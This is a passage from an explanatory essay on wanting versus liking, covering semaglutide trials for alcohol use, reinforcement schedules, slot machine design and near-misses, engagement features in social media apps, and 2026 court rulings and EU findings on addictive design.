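The newest candidates are drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Patients who took them for diabetes or obesity reported losing interest in drinking. In Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, 48 people who weren't seeking treatment received weekly injections of either semaglutide (one of these drugs) or a placebo. Before treatment and after eight weeks, they sat in a laboratory with their favourite drink. They could earn money by putting off the first sip for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they pleased.

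Semaglutide reduced participants' weekly craving and how much they drank in the laboratory, but not the number of days they drank. It also did not make them wait longer before the first sip, as one might expect if it had made them want the drink less. Only 25 people provided complete data on the amount drunk, partly because some chose not to drink at all.

*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) was a larger trial that gave 108 patients with obesity a higher dose or placebo for 26 weeks, along with cognitive behavioural therapy. Its authors include Koob and Volkow, who disagree with Robinson and Berridge about what drives addiction. At the start, the patients drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. Heavy drinking fell by about 12 days a month with semaglutide and 8 with placebo, an adjusted difference of about 4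 days. Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo.

This effect is larger than naltrexone's, although the trials involved different patients and nobody has compared the drugs directly. Craving fell in Klausen and colleagues' trial. The endpoints included quality of life, liver enzymes and waist size, but not how much the patients enjoyed a drink, so the effect on pleasure is unknown.

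Pleasure may well have fallen too. Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group, and 24% of the semaglutide group developed an aversion to some food, compared with 2% of the placebo group. Rats that become ill after a sweet drink later gape when they taste it, which is a sign of disgust, so a drug that causes nausea could plausibly make alcohol less pleasant in the same way. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation because it was mostly short-lived, but a learned aversion can outlast the illness that caused it. Many patients may also have guessed from the side effects which treatment they were getting, even though they wore blindfolds and headphones during the injections.

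*When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) compares these results with a trial of semaglutide tablets that Joseph Schacht and colleagues published in July 2026. The tablets reduced heavy drinking and everyday craving, but not the craving that alcohol cues produced in the laboratory, which was the trial's main measure. In an earlier trial, a related drug, exenatide, reduced the brain's response to alcohol cues but did not reduce the number of heavy drinking days among patients overall.

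This is a problem for a theory in which cues drive relapse. If these drugs worked by weakening the reaction to cues, that reaction and drinking should have changed together. The flight attendant study suggests a possible defence, that a laboratory may suppress the craving people feel at home, but this doesn't explain the exenatide result. *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption*, in Psychiatric News, also reports the researchers' caution that the results may not apply to people who drink for relief rather than reward, the group Koob's theory describes best.

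One treatment experiment measured both wanting and liking. In *Ketamine can reduce harmful drinking by pharmacologically rewriting drinking memories*, harmful drinkers received ketamine after the researchers prompted them to recall memories of drinking. The idea was that a recalled memory is briefly open to change, and that the drug would interfere with storing it again. On day 10, they felt less urge to drink a beer in front of them than on day 1, and less urge for more after tasting it. They also enjoyed it less. The control groups did not change.

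The effect size for enjoyment while drinking was less than half that for the urge to continue, but both fell, so the experiment can't show that reducing wanting is enough. Someone who no longer feels drawn to beer may also rate it lower, and a changed memory could separately affect how beer tastes and the urge to drink it.

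## How unpredictable rewards and gambling machines increase pursuit

People can become addicted to gambling without taking any drug. Researchers rank slot machines among the most addictive forms of gambling, even though players lose money on average. *Associations Between Taq1A/C957T Polymorphic Variants and Autonomic Responsivity*, a study of gamblers' bodily reactions, attributes their addictiveness mainly to rapid betting and random rewards. Experiments with animals show the effect of random rewards alone.

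### Reinforcement schedules

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Ratio schedules depend on the number of responses, and interval schedules depend on the time since the last reward. Either kind can be fixed or variable.

| Schedule | When a rat earns a pellet | Typical pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After every 10th press | Fast, with a pause after each pellet |
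| Variable ratio | After 10 presses on average, sometimes 2 and sometimes 25 | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | For the first press after each full minute | Slow at first, faster as the minute ends |
| Variable interval | For the first press after a wait that averages one minute | Moderate and steady |

All four schedules reward only some responses, which is called intermittent reinforcement. Variable-ratio schedules produce fast pressing partly because faster pressing earns more food. If a pellet takes ten presses on average, a rat that goes from 30 presses a minute to 60 doubles its pellets from three a minute to six. On a variable-interval schedule that makes about one pellet available each minute, it would gain almost nothing by pressing faster. Unpredictability also removes the reason to pause. On a fixed ratio of 10, a rat that has just eaten is always ten presses from its next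 pellet, but on a variable ratio the next press might earn one.

Slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, a close relative of the variable-ratio schedule. It gives every response the same chance of reward, rather than following a prepared list of how many responses each reward requires. A machine that pays on average one spin in five is therefore no more likely to pay after twenty losses than after one.

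Animals that have received only occasional rewards also keep responding longer when the rewards stop, which psychologists call the partial-reinforcement effect. One reason is that the change is hard to notice. A single failure reveals it if every press has been rewarded, but if only one press in five has been rewarded, ten failures in a row happen by chance about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). Animals may also learn to persist through frustration, because a run of failures has often ended in food.

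In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) had students play a simple game in which each play cost 5 cents and one in five won 40 cents. After 300 plays the game stopped paying, and nobody told the players. Many of them kept going for more than 100 further plays and lost money they had already earned.

This persistence doesn't require wanting in the special sense. The students had been gaining 3 cents a play on average, so someone calmly trying to earn money might also have needed a long losing run to conclude that the game had changed.

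### Unreliable cues

Sign-tracking tests can show whether uncertainty changes how strongly a cue attracts a rat, because the food comes whatever the rat does. Anselme, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Replacement of goal-tracking by sign-tracking under reward uncertainty*, varied whether food followed a lever, how much food came, or both. In the version they published in 2013, food followed the least predictable lever on only half of its appearances, and the amount varied between one, two and three pellets. Rats approached and nibbled this lever more than one that always led to the same reward. Rats that had already learned a reliable lever also approached it more after it became unreliable. A dopamine-blocking drug impaired the approach.

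The effect can also outlast the uncertainty. Robinson, Anselme and colleagues found that rats exposed to uncertainty early on remained more attracted to the cues, and were also attracted to cues that rats normally find unappealing (*Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience*, 2014).

According to Heck and colleagues, the finding that unpredictable rewards increase pursuit is robust across species, but incentive salience theory doesn't predict it. In Zhang and colleagues' formula for a cue's pull, a cue that always comes before a reward worth 10 has a learned value of 10, and one that comes before it half the time has a learned value of 5. For the unreliable cue to have the stronger pull, the multiplier κ would have to be more than twice as high for that cue, and nothing in the formula makes it higher.

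One possible reason is that uncertain reward makes the dopamine system more responsive, somewhat as repeated drug use does. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which animals that had been exposed to uncertain cues and food later moved more after a dose of amphetamine. They also took more amphetamine when they could give it to themselves, and the drug sensitized their mesolimbic dopamine system more strongly. This helps explain how gambling could come to resemble drug addiction, but because these effects follow long exposure, they explain less about why an unreliable cue attracts a rat in the first place.

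Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003), in *Discrete Coding of Reward Probability and Uncertainty by Dopamine Neurons*, recorded dopamine neurons in two monkeys after teaching them that different pictures meant a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of a drink two seconds later. The size of the neurons' brief bursts of firing depended on the prediction error, so an unlikely drink produced a larger burst than a likely one. Some neurons also fired more and more from when the picture appeared until the drink was due. At a 50% chance, 29% of the 188 neurons did this, compared with 9% when the drink was certain. This increase was greater when the possible drinks differed more in size, and it did not occur when the uncertain event was another picture instead of a drink.

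Fiorillo and colleagues suggested that this extra dopamine might help make gambling rewarding even though losses outnumber wins. In nature, an animal drawn to an uncertain cue may learn what predicts food, but in a casino the odds are fixed and there is nothing useful to learn.

The monkeys' behaviour doesn't fit this neatly, however. They licked more in anticipation as the drink became more likely, and most when it was certain. Yael Niv and colleagues also argued in 2005 that the climb could be a product of averaging. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they can speed up much more than they can slow down. If each trial contains brief signals in both directions, the average over many trials will show a rise that doesn't occur in any single trial.

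### Inside a slot machine

A modern slot machine is a computer that displays reels. Its program runs through about 4.3 billion numbers at roughly 1,000 a second, and the number it has reached when the player presses the button determines the result, which the reels then display.

Fast play accounts for much of the money people lose on slot machines. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) puts the usual pace at one spin every three to six seconds. Suppose a woman bets 1.00 every six seconds on a machine that pays back 90% of the money bet. In an hour she bets 600.00 and loses an average of 60.00. At one spin every three seconds, her average loss would be 120.00.

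She doesn't need to bring 600.00 to bet that much in an hour at the slower pace, because she bets her returns again. She loses an average of 10% of every bet, so if she arrives with 60.00, the hour costs her, on average, all of it. If she knows the payback is 90%, she may expect to go home with 54.00, because she applies the 10% loss to the money she brought instead of to each bet.

Many machines also use virtual reels, which make some symbols much rarer than they look. Suppose a reel shows 20 symbols, but the program chooses among 100 numbers. The designer assigns one number to the jackpot symbol and ten to each of the positions just above and below it. The player sees one jackpot symbol among 20 and may assume a 5% chance of landing it on that reel. The real chance is 1%, and the jackpot symbol stops next to the winning line on one spin in five. This can produce a near-miss, a loss that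 looks almost like a win. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, identifies virtual reels as a frequent source of near-misses.

Designers can also present a loss as a win. A player who bets 1.00 and gets 0.30 back has lost 0.70, but the machine flashes the matching symbols and plays music as it adds up the 0.30. This happens when people bet on several lines across the screen at once and only one or two of them pay. Dixon and colleagues obtained the design documents for a 15-line game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania and worked through all 259,440,000 possible results.

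| Lines bet on | Real wins | Losses presented as wins | Plain losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

A slot machine player who bets on one line hears the winning music about once in 20 spins. Betting on all 15 lines raises that to about once in three, but more than half of those times the player has lost money on the spin. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* notes that players tend to bet on as many lines as they can.

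Dixon and colleagues then gave students with no recent experience of casino slot machines $200 to play the game. They measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, which rises with sweating and so with arousal. In the 40 students who gave usable readings, a loss presented as a win produced about as much arousal as a real win, and both produced more than a plain loss. However, the players' heart rates slowed briefly after real wins and not after disguised losses. Arousal is not pleasure, so the experiment leaves open whether the players enjoyed the disguised losses.

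The sounds also affect what players remember. Stop Predatory Gambling's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013) describes another of Dixon's experiments, in which players who had won 28 times estimated 33 wins after playing without sound and 36 after playing with it. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) played a negative sound after disguised losses. Players usually pause a little longer after a win before spinning again, and with the negative sound their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses.

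The designers know about the effect. One of them, Nathan Leland, told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that "Positive reinforcement hides loss."

### Near-misses

In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues built a simplified gambling machine with two reels. On some rounds the volunteer chose a symbol on the left reel, and on others the computer chose it. The right reel then spun, and the volunteer won 50 pence if it stopped on the same symbol, which happened on one round in six. On two rounds in six the symbol stopped one place away, a near-miss, and on the rest it stopped further off.

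After each round, 40 volunteers rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the symbol themselves, a near-miss pleased them less than an ordinary miss but made them want to continue more. The increase came mostly from rounds where the symbol passed through the winning line and stopped just beyond it.

These volunteers were healthy and had taken no drugs, yet their pleasure fell while their desire to play rose. Because the ratings moved in opposite directions, one can't simply have carried over into the other. But the pleasure rating was about the result of one round, while the desire rating was about the game as a whole. Similarly, someone who narrowly fails a driving test may be unhappy with the result and keener than ever to try again.

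Near-misses increased the desire to continue only when the volunteers had chosen the symbol themselves. Clark and colleagues think people mistake a near-miss for a sign of growing skill, as it would be in darts. If so, the volunteers had a mistaken belief about their chances, and their desire to go on was at least partly considered desire. Brain scans of 15 other volunteers partly support this reading. Near-misses increased activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, whether the volunteer or the computer had chosen the symbol. That activity alone therefore can't explain why the desire to play rose only when the volunteer had chosen.

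*Autonomic responses during Gambling* lists several later studies in which near-misses frustrated players but also made them want to keep playing. It is much less clear whether near-misses make people play more. B. F. Skinner, who pioneered the study of reinforcement schedules, suggested in 1953 that they do, and *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, a 2026 paper, still states that play lasts longest when about 30% of spins are near-misses.

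Pisklak and colleagues trace that figure to a 2001 experiment and find the evidence weak. After the wins stopped, players who had seen 30% near-misses made about 10 more plays on average, compared with 6 or 7 for those who had seen 15% or 45%. The spread within each group was larger than its average, and the researchers had removed the near-misses as well as the wins during the test. Another well-known experiment did find that near-misses prolonged play, but during training every win had followed a near-miss. Players had seen 12 near-misses and 9 wins, so a near-miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, whereas on a normal machine it doesn't change the odds.

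Their own experiments found no reliable effect either. Eight pigeons pecked a key for food while three circles lit up like reels. When the food stopped, either near-misses or less win-like losses replaced the wins. In one version, the pigeons pecked about 613 times with near-misses and 784 times with the other losses. In another, they pecked 678 times with near-misses and 573 times with the other losses. Neither difference was statistically significant. The kind of loss also made no significant difference among the 178 students who kept playing after their game stopped paying.

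In a further experiment, pigeons saw one coloured circle before food and another when no food was coming. Nearly all their pecks at the two circles went to the one that came before food, though pecking it earned nothing. When the food stopped, the birds worked the key equally hard whether that circle appeared after 80% or 20% of their pecks at the key. Either a cue can strongly attract an animal without making it work longer, or this kind of test is too insensitive to detect the effect. If the test is insensitive, its failure to find a near-miss effect is weaker evidence against one.

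Pigeons and people may also differ. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that people prefer machines with more near-misses when the chance of winning is the same, while pigeons tend to avoid them. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that near-misses make people feel like playing, but poor evidence that they prolong play. A study of 36 players' records from electronic roulette in a real casino, which Pisklak and colleagues also cite, found that near-misses did not increase the time spent playing or the number of bets.

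### Gambling disorder

Most people who gamble don't develop a serious problem. Clark and colleagues put the share who do at 1 to 5%. Gambling disorder is the diagnosis for people who keep gambling despite the harm it does them.

Brain scans of people with gambling problems partly resemble those of people addicted to drugs. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which gambling-related pictures and other cues produced unusually strong responses in the reward systems of compulsive gamblers. In another study, people with gambling problems released more dopamine than others after taking amphetamine. Sensitization would produce this result, whereas Volkow's account of drug addiction emphasises a shortage of dopamine.

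None of this shows whether the strong dopamine reactions or the gambling problem came first. People whose dopamine systems react strongly may be more likely to develop a problem, or years of uncertain rewards may have changed their brains, as uncertain food rewards seem to do in animals. Pisklak and colleagues raise the same problem with studies in which near-misses produced brain responses in problem gamblers but not in others. The clearest evidence that dopamine can cause compulsive gambling still comes from Parkinson's patients whose urge to gamble began after they started taking a drug and faded when they stopped.

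Gamblers differ greatly in what they say about enjoyment. Schüll spent years interviewing people in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). One heavy player, whom she calls Mollie, told her that she wasn't playing to win. She played to keep playing, and to stay in what she called the machine zone, where nothing else mattered.

Mollie's account fits wanting better than a love of winning. But the zone may be pleasant, or at least a relief from something worse, in which case she was getting what she played for. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* uses the term "dark flow" for an enjoyable but harmful absorption in slot machines, and considers its link with depression. An hour without painful thoughts may be worth something to a depressed person, even though it costs money.

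Many others enjoy gambling. In the Gambling Survey for Great Britain, most people who had gambled in the past year gave fun as one of their reasons, although more mentioned the chance of winning a lot of money. A casino could not tell from its records of bets and hours whether someone was enjoying a night out or longing to stop, unless the pattern of play also differed.

### Limits on speed and stakes

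The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling, an international group of experts that reported in October 2024, estimated that about 80 million adults worldwide have gambling disorder or problematic gambling. It also estimated that nearly 16% of adults who use online casino or slot games have gambling disorder. Some of them may have had a problem before they chose these games, so the figure doesn't show how much harm the games cause. The commission argued that governments should regulate gambling products and their marketing instead of relying on players to control themselves.

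Britain has regulated several of the features described above. In 2019 the government cut the maximum bet on fixed-odds betting terminals, the electronic roulette machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. Luke Clark and Steve Sharman had pointed out that these machines too can present losses as wins, in a commentary described by the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2014). Since 2021, online slots have had to take at least 2.5 seconds a spin, and they may celebrate a return only if it exceeds the bet. In 2025 the government limited online slot bets to £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24.

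The case for these limits doesn't depend on the dispute over near-misses, because smaller and slower bets directly reduce losses unless people play longer to compensate. Players can still lose a lot under the limits. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour. With a 90% payback, they would lose an average of £720 an hour at £5 a spin and £288 at £2.

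## How apps built for attention increase use

Most social media apps are free and earn money from advertising, so the companies that run them profit when people stay longer and come back more often. Companies measure this pursuit as engagement, using records such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and return visits.

Critics often compare these apps to slot machines. The comparison has some merit, since users can't predict how good the next video will be, and animals work harder for unpredictable rewards. But an app has several features that may increase use in different ways, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

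### The features

An endless feed loads new posts as the user scrolls. Critics think it increases use by removing a natural stopping point. In 2022, Amanda Baughan and colleagues tested this with 43 Twitter users, who read their feeds through a custom app. Some versions showed readers which posts they had already seen, or let them sort accounts into shorter lists. These changes reduced the spells in which people scrolled unaware of what they were doing. Some users described such spells as a welcome break, while others felt afterwards that they had wasted their time. The experiment was small and tested several changes, so it can't show how much extra use an endless feed causes.

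Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. This could increase viewing without making the next video more attractive, because stopping takes more effort than continuing. In an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that people watched less per day and in shorter sessions with autoplay off. This is good evidence that autoplay increases use, though its effect may be different for 20-second clips than for hour-long dramas.

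Of the features in these apps, notifications look most like the cues described in incentive salience theory. A buzz that has often come before a friend's message could by itself make a person want to check their phone. The evidence that notifications drive use is weaker than one might expect. Maxi Heitmayer and Saadi Lahlou had 37 people wear small cameras and found that only about 11% of their interactions with their phones began with a notification. In a later experiment by Dekker and colleagues, asking people to turn notifications off for a week did not reduce how long they used their phones or how often they checked them.

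These results don't rule out a role for cues, because boredom, a queue or the sight of the phone can also become a cue. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues found in 2019 that people felt better when their notifications arrived in three batches a day, but people who got no notifications felt more anxious about what they were missing.

Apps with ranked feeds choose what each user sees next, usually by predicting what will hold their attention. The best evidence that ranking increases use comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner, Meta, around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the ranked one. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the apps. That doesn't show that ranking creates wanting without liking, because people may also have enjoyed the chronological feed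 less.

Ranking can also lead people towards material that makes them feel worse. Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) that the organisation's research found a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some expressing suicidal thoughts, in under an hour. Such research can show what the system recommends, but not how many children see such a stream or how it affects them.

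### Likes and the timing of posts

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Björn Lindström and colleagues tested whether likes affect posting the way food affects lever pressing. They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on forums about subjects such as fashion and gardening.

Their model applies Yael Niv's theory of working speed, which weighs effort against delay, to posting. In a simple version of the theory, the total cost of waiting a time τ before the next post is

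cost = C/τ + Rτ

Here C measures the effort of posting quickly, and R is the person's recent average number of likes per day. The best wait between posts, τ, is the square root of C/R. If C is 16 and R is 1, the best wait is four days. If R rises to 4, it falls to two days.

The people in the data behaved roughly as the model predicts, posting at shorter intervals when their average rate of likes was higher. Popular people might post more often for other reasons, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 volunteers posted images and the researchers controlled the likes they received. The volunteers posted faster when likes were more plentiful.

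This is good evidence that likes reinforce posting. But someone who enjoys approval would also post more when they get more of it, so the result doesn't show whether wanting or liking drives the posting. It also explains only posting, while many people spend most of their time on these apps looking at other people's posts.

### Paying people to leave

Researchers can compare how much people use an app with how much they benefit from it by having some of them stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the people who would do it for less than $102, paid them $102, and checked that their accounts stayed closed.

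People who were paid to leave Facebook gained an average of an hour a day, and spent some of it watching television alone and some with family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, and they asked for less money to give it up again.

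A typical user valued 28 hours of Facebook at $100, or about $3.60 an hour, yet people who gave it up were slightly better off on average. Some people may still have benefited from using it, and the main comparison excluded anyone who wanted more than $102 to leave. The volunteers also knew whether they had left, which could have affected how they rated their lives.

A much larger experiment during the 2020 election found smaller effects. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by about 0.06 standard deviations more on a measure of happiness, anxiety and depression than people who left for only one week. The improvement for Instagram was about 0.04.

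These results show that the payment people would accept to give up an app can overstate how much it benefits them. They don't show that people wanted the app without liking it, because the researchers asked about life and mood in general, not about pleasure while scrolling. Someone could enjoy every minute on Facebook and still be worse off for having missed sleep or an evening with friends. The continued drop in use also suggests that some of the original use was habit.

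### Habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure these influences in *Digital Addiction*. About 2,000 Android users installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid one randomly chosen group to cut down for three weeks, and its use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If people had decided afresh each day how much to use the apps, past payments should have made no difference, so the lasting reduction is evidence of habit.

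Another group could set daily time limits for themselves, which took effect the next day. This reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although nobody paid them to set limits. People who expected to use the apps only as much as they thought best would have no reason to set a binding limit, so many evidently expected to be tempted to use them more.

The figure of 31% comes from an economic model fitted to these results. In the model, a person choosing whether to open an app feels an extra temptation that they would not have counted if they had decided beforehand. The researchers estimated that use would fall by 31% without this temptation and the habits it had helped to create. For people who used the apps for well over two hours a day, that is roughly 45 minutes. Unlike the directly measured drop of 22 minutes, the 31% depends on the model's assumptions about how people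 form habits and how well they foresee their own temptation.

The temptation in this model resembles wanting that conflicts with what people would choose on reflection, but it could equally include liking, since people are also tempted by things they enjoy and later regret. The experiment shows that people often use these apps more than they had decided to, but it doesn't show whether they enjoy the extra time.

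### Staying because others stay

People can also keep using an app because everyone they know does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered over 1,000 American college students real payments to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They also asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have everyone in their network deactivate together.

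| Platform | Average payment needed to leave alone | Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

The students would have to be paid to quit Instagram on their own, but they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included. A student who is the only one off Instagram misses the party invitations and the jokes, and the app may be worth using only because others are on it. The researchers call this a trap, since each student's decision to stay makes it harder for the others to leave.

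This explanation doesn't require wanting, habit or weak self-control, because the students could be calmly making a good choice given what everyone else does. A learner who saw them open TikTok every day would be right to infer that they preferred using it to being left out, but wrong to infer that they were glad it existed.

To find wanting without liking, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Niklas Ihssen and Michael Wadsley did this with questionnaires in a 2021 paper applying Robinson and Berridge's theory to social networking sites. Wanting predicted how often people checked the sites and how problematic their use was, but liking did not. This is the most direct support for the theory among these studies, but it is a correlation. Ratings of wanting also may not reflect a change in how hard people will work, as happened in Korb and colleagues' experiment.

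### The dispute over addiction

Psychologists disagree about whether any of this amounts to addiction. Doctors have no blood test for it, and the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses classes only one behaviour, gambling, as an addiction alongside drug use. *Techdirt*, a technology site critical of the lawsuits, quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi's summary of both sides in *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). Some researchers, she writes, think compulsive use has enough features of addiction to justify the diagnosis, including loss of control, withdrawal-like symptoms, and continued use despite harm. Others object that the evidence relies on self-reports, that other researchers have not replicated the findings, and that many heavy users show no serious impairment unless they already had other problems.

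Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, found that people tend to mislabel their own social media use as addiction. Among the Instagram users they surveyed, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In an experiment, people prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more. Anderson and Wood think that most frequent use is habit. Someone who opens Instagram without thinking whenever they sit down may have no craving and little trouble putting the phone away when they notice.

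Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide some of the strongest evidence on the other side. They followed more than 4,000 American children from about the age of ten and asked repeatedly about signs of addictive use, such as being unable to stop or becoming upset without the app. Children with high or increasing signs of addictive social media use had roughly two to three times the risk of later suicidal behaviour or thoughts. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict this risk. A troubled child may turn to an app for relief, so the study can't show that addictive use caused the harm, but it suggests that craving and loss of control matter more than hours of use.

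Nesi's position fits both sets of findings. She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for the vast majority. She adds that using it for everyone weakens the case for holding companies responsible, because it shifts attention from the product's design to the user's diagnosis.

Even for the small group, the parallel with drugs is incomplete, because researchers have no comparable evidence that social media sensitizes the dopamine system.

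### What courts and regulators have decided

Courts have mostly asked whether a company was careless, misled the public or created a public nuisance, and they can answer those questions without deciding the scientific dispute. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing features that harmed a young woman's mental health, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury awarded her $6 million, which a law scholar writing in DT Next breaks down as $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta is appealing. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not in one person's case, so its verdict can't show how many users an app harms.

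New Mexico's case covered sexual exploitation as well as addictive design. In March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where that harms teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million on top of the jury's award, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026).

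He also limited under-18s in New Mexico to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. But he ruled that he could not order changes to the ranking algorithm, the endless feed or autoplay. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he cited the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta said it would appeal. (A separate New Mexico penalty of $25 billion, which The Korea Times mentions in *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, concerned privacy and hate speech, not addictive design.)

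On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, days into a federal trial in California. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed over ten years and about $5 billion depends on rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, as Varsha Bansal and Justin Hendrix explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), so the deal contains no legal finding that its apps are addictive.

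The settlement limits under-18s to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and blocks both apps from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent changes the setting. These two measures last five years, or ten if the rivals join. An independent auditor will check compliance.

The European Commission has asked Meta for different changes, and the two approaches differ most on the endless feed. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026) says that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of its design, which the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to do.

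| Feature | Meta's US settlement, for teenagers | European Commission's preliminary view |
|---|---|---|
| Endless feed | Remains, with prompts after every 15 minutes | Off by default |
| Autoplay | Users can turn it off | Off by default |
| Notifications | Mostly muted at night and in school hours | Named as a concern, with no specific change suggested |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Not named |
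| Ranked recommendations | Users can choose a chronological feed | Ranking based less on engagement |

A setting that teenagers must find and change themselves will probably do less than a new default. *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, criticises the settlement for leaving key features that maximise engagement on by default. But evidence for the endless feed's effect is limited, so regulators who focus on that feature are relying more on a plausible mechanism than on measured results.

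The Commission had already reached a similar preliminary conclusion about TikTok in February. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), argues that constant new content fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". This combines two mechanisms that researchers treat separately, since an urge to scroll suggests wanting, while scrolling on autopilot suggests habit. A pause that interrupts the habit may do little to reduce a craving.

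In Los Angeles, the second trial over claims by young users ended without a verdict. Two teenagers had blamed features such as autoplay and the endless feed for their compulsive use. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled first. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that Snap, the owner of Snapchat and the only remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, after jury selection had begun. The companies deny designing their apps to addict young people. Thousands of other lawsuits remain.

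On 6 November the Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok, this time about its recommendations. According to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely more on what users say they want. It also found that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change which videos appear. The Commission is in effect asking TikTok to give more weight to considered desire and less to pursuit. TikTok called the findings fundamentally inaccurate.

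All the Commission's findings on addictive design are still preliminary, and the companies can contest them before any decision. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has not fined TikTok since it opened its first case against the company in February 2024, according to wallstreetONLINE's *TikTok gefährdet mentale Gesundheit*. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable.

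## What a learner can and cannot infer from pursuit

The European Commission wants TikTok to rely less on viewing time when it works out what people value. But it is usually sensible to infer what people value from what they pursue, and we start doing this before we can walk.

### Reading value from effort

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed animations to 80 babies. In the first experiment, a circle jumped a low barrier to reach a square but turned back from a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach a triangle but turned back from a tall one. The circle reached the two characters equally often, so the babies couldn't use the number of visits to tell which one it preferred.

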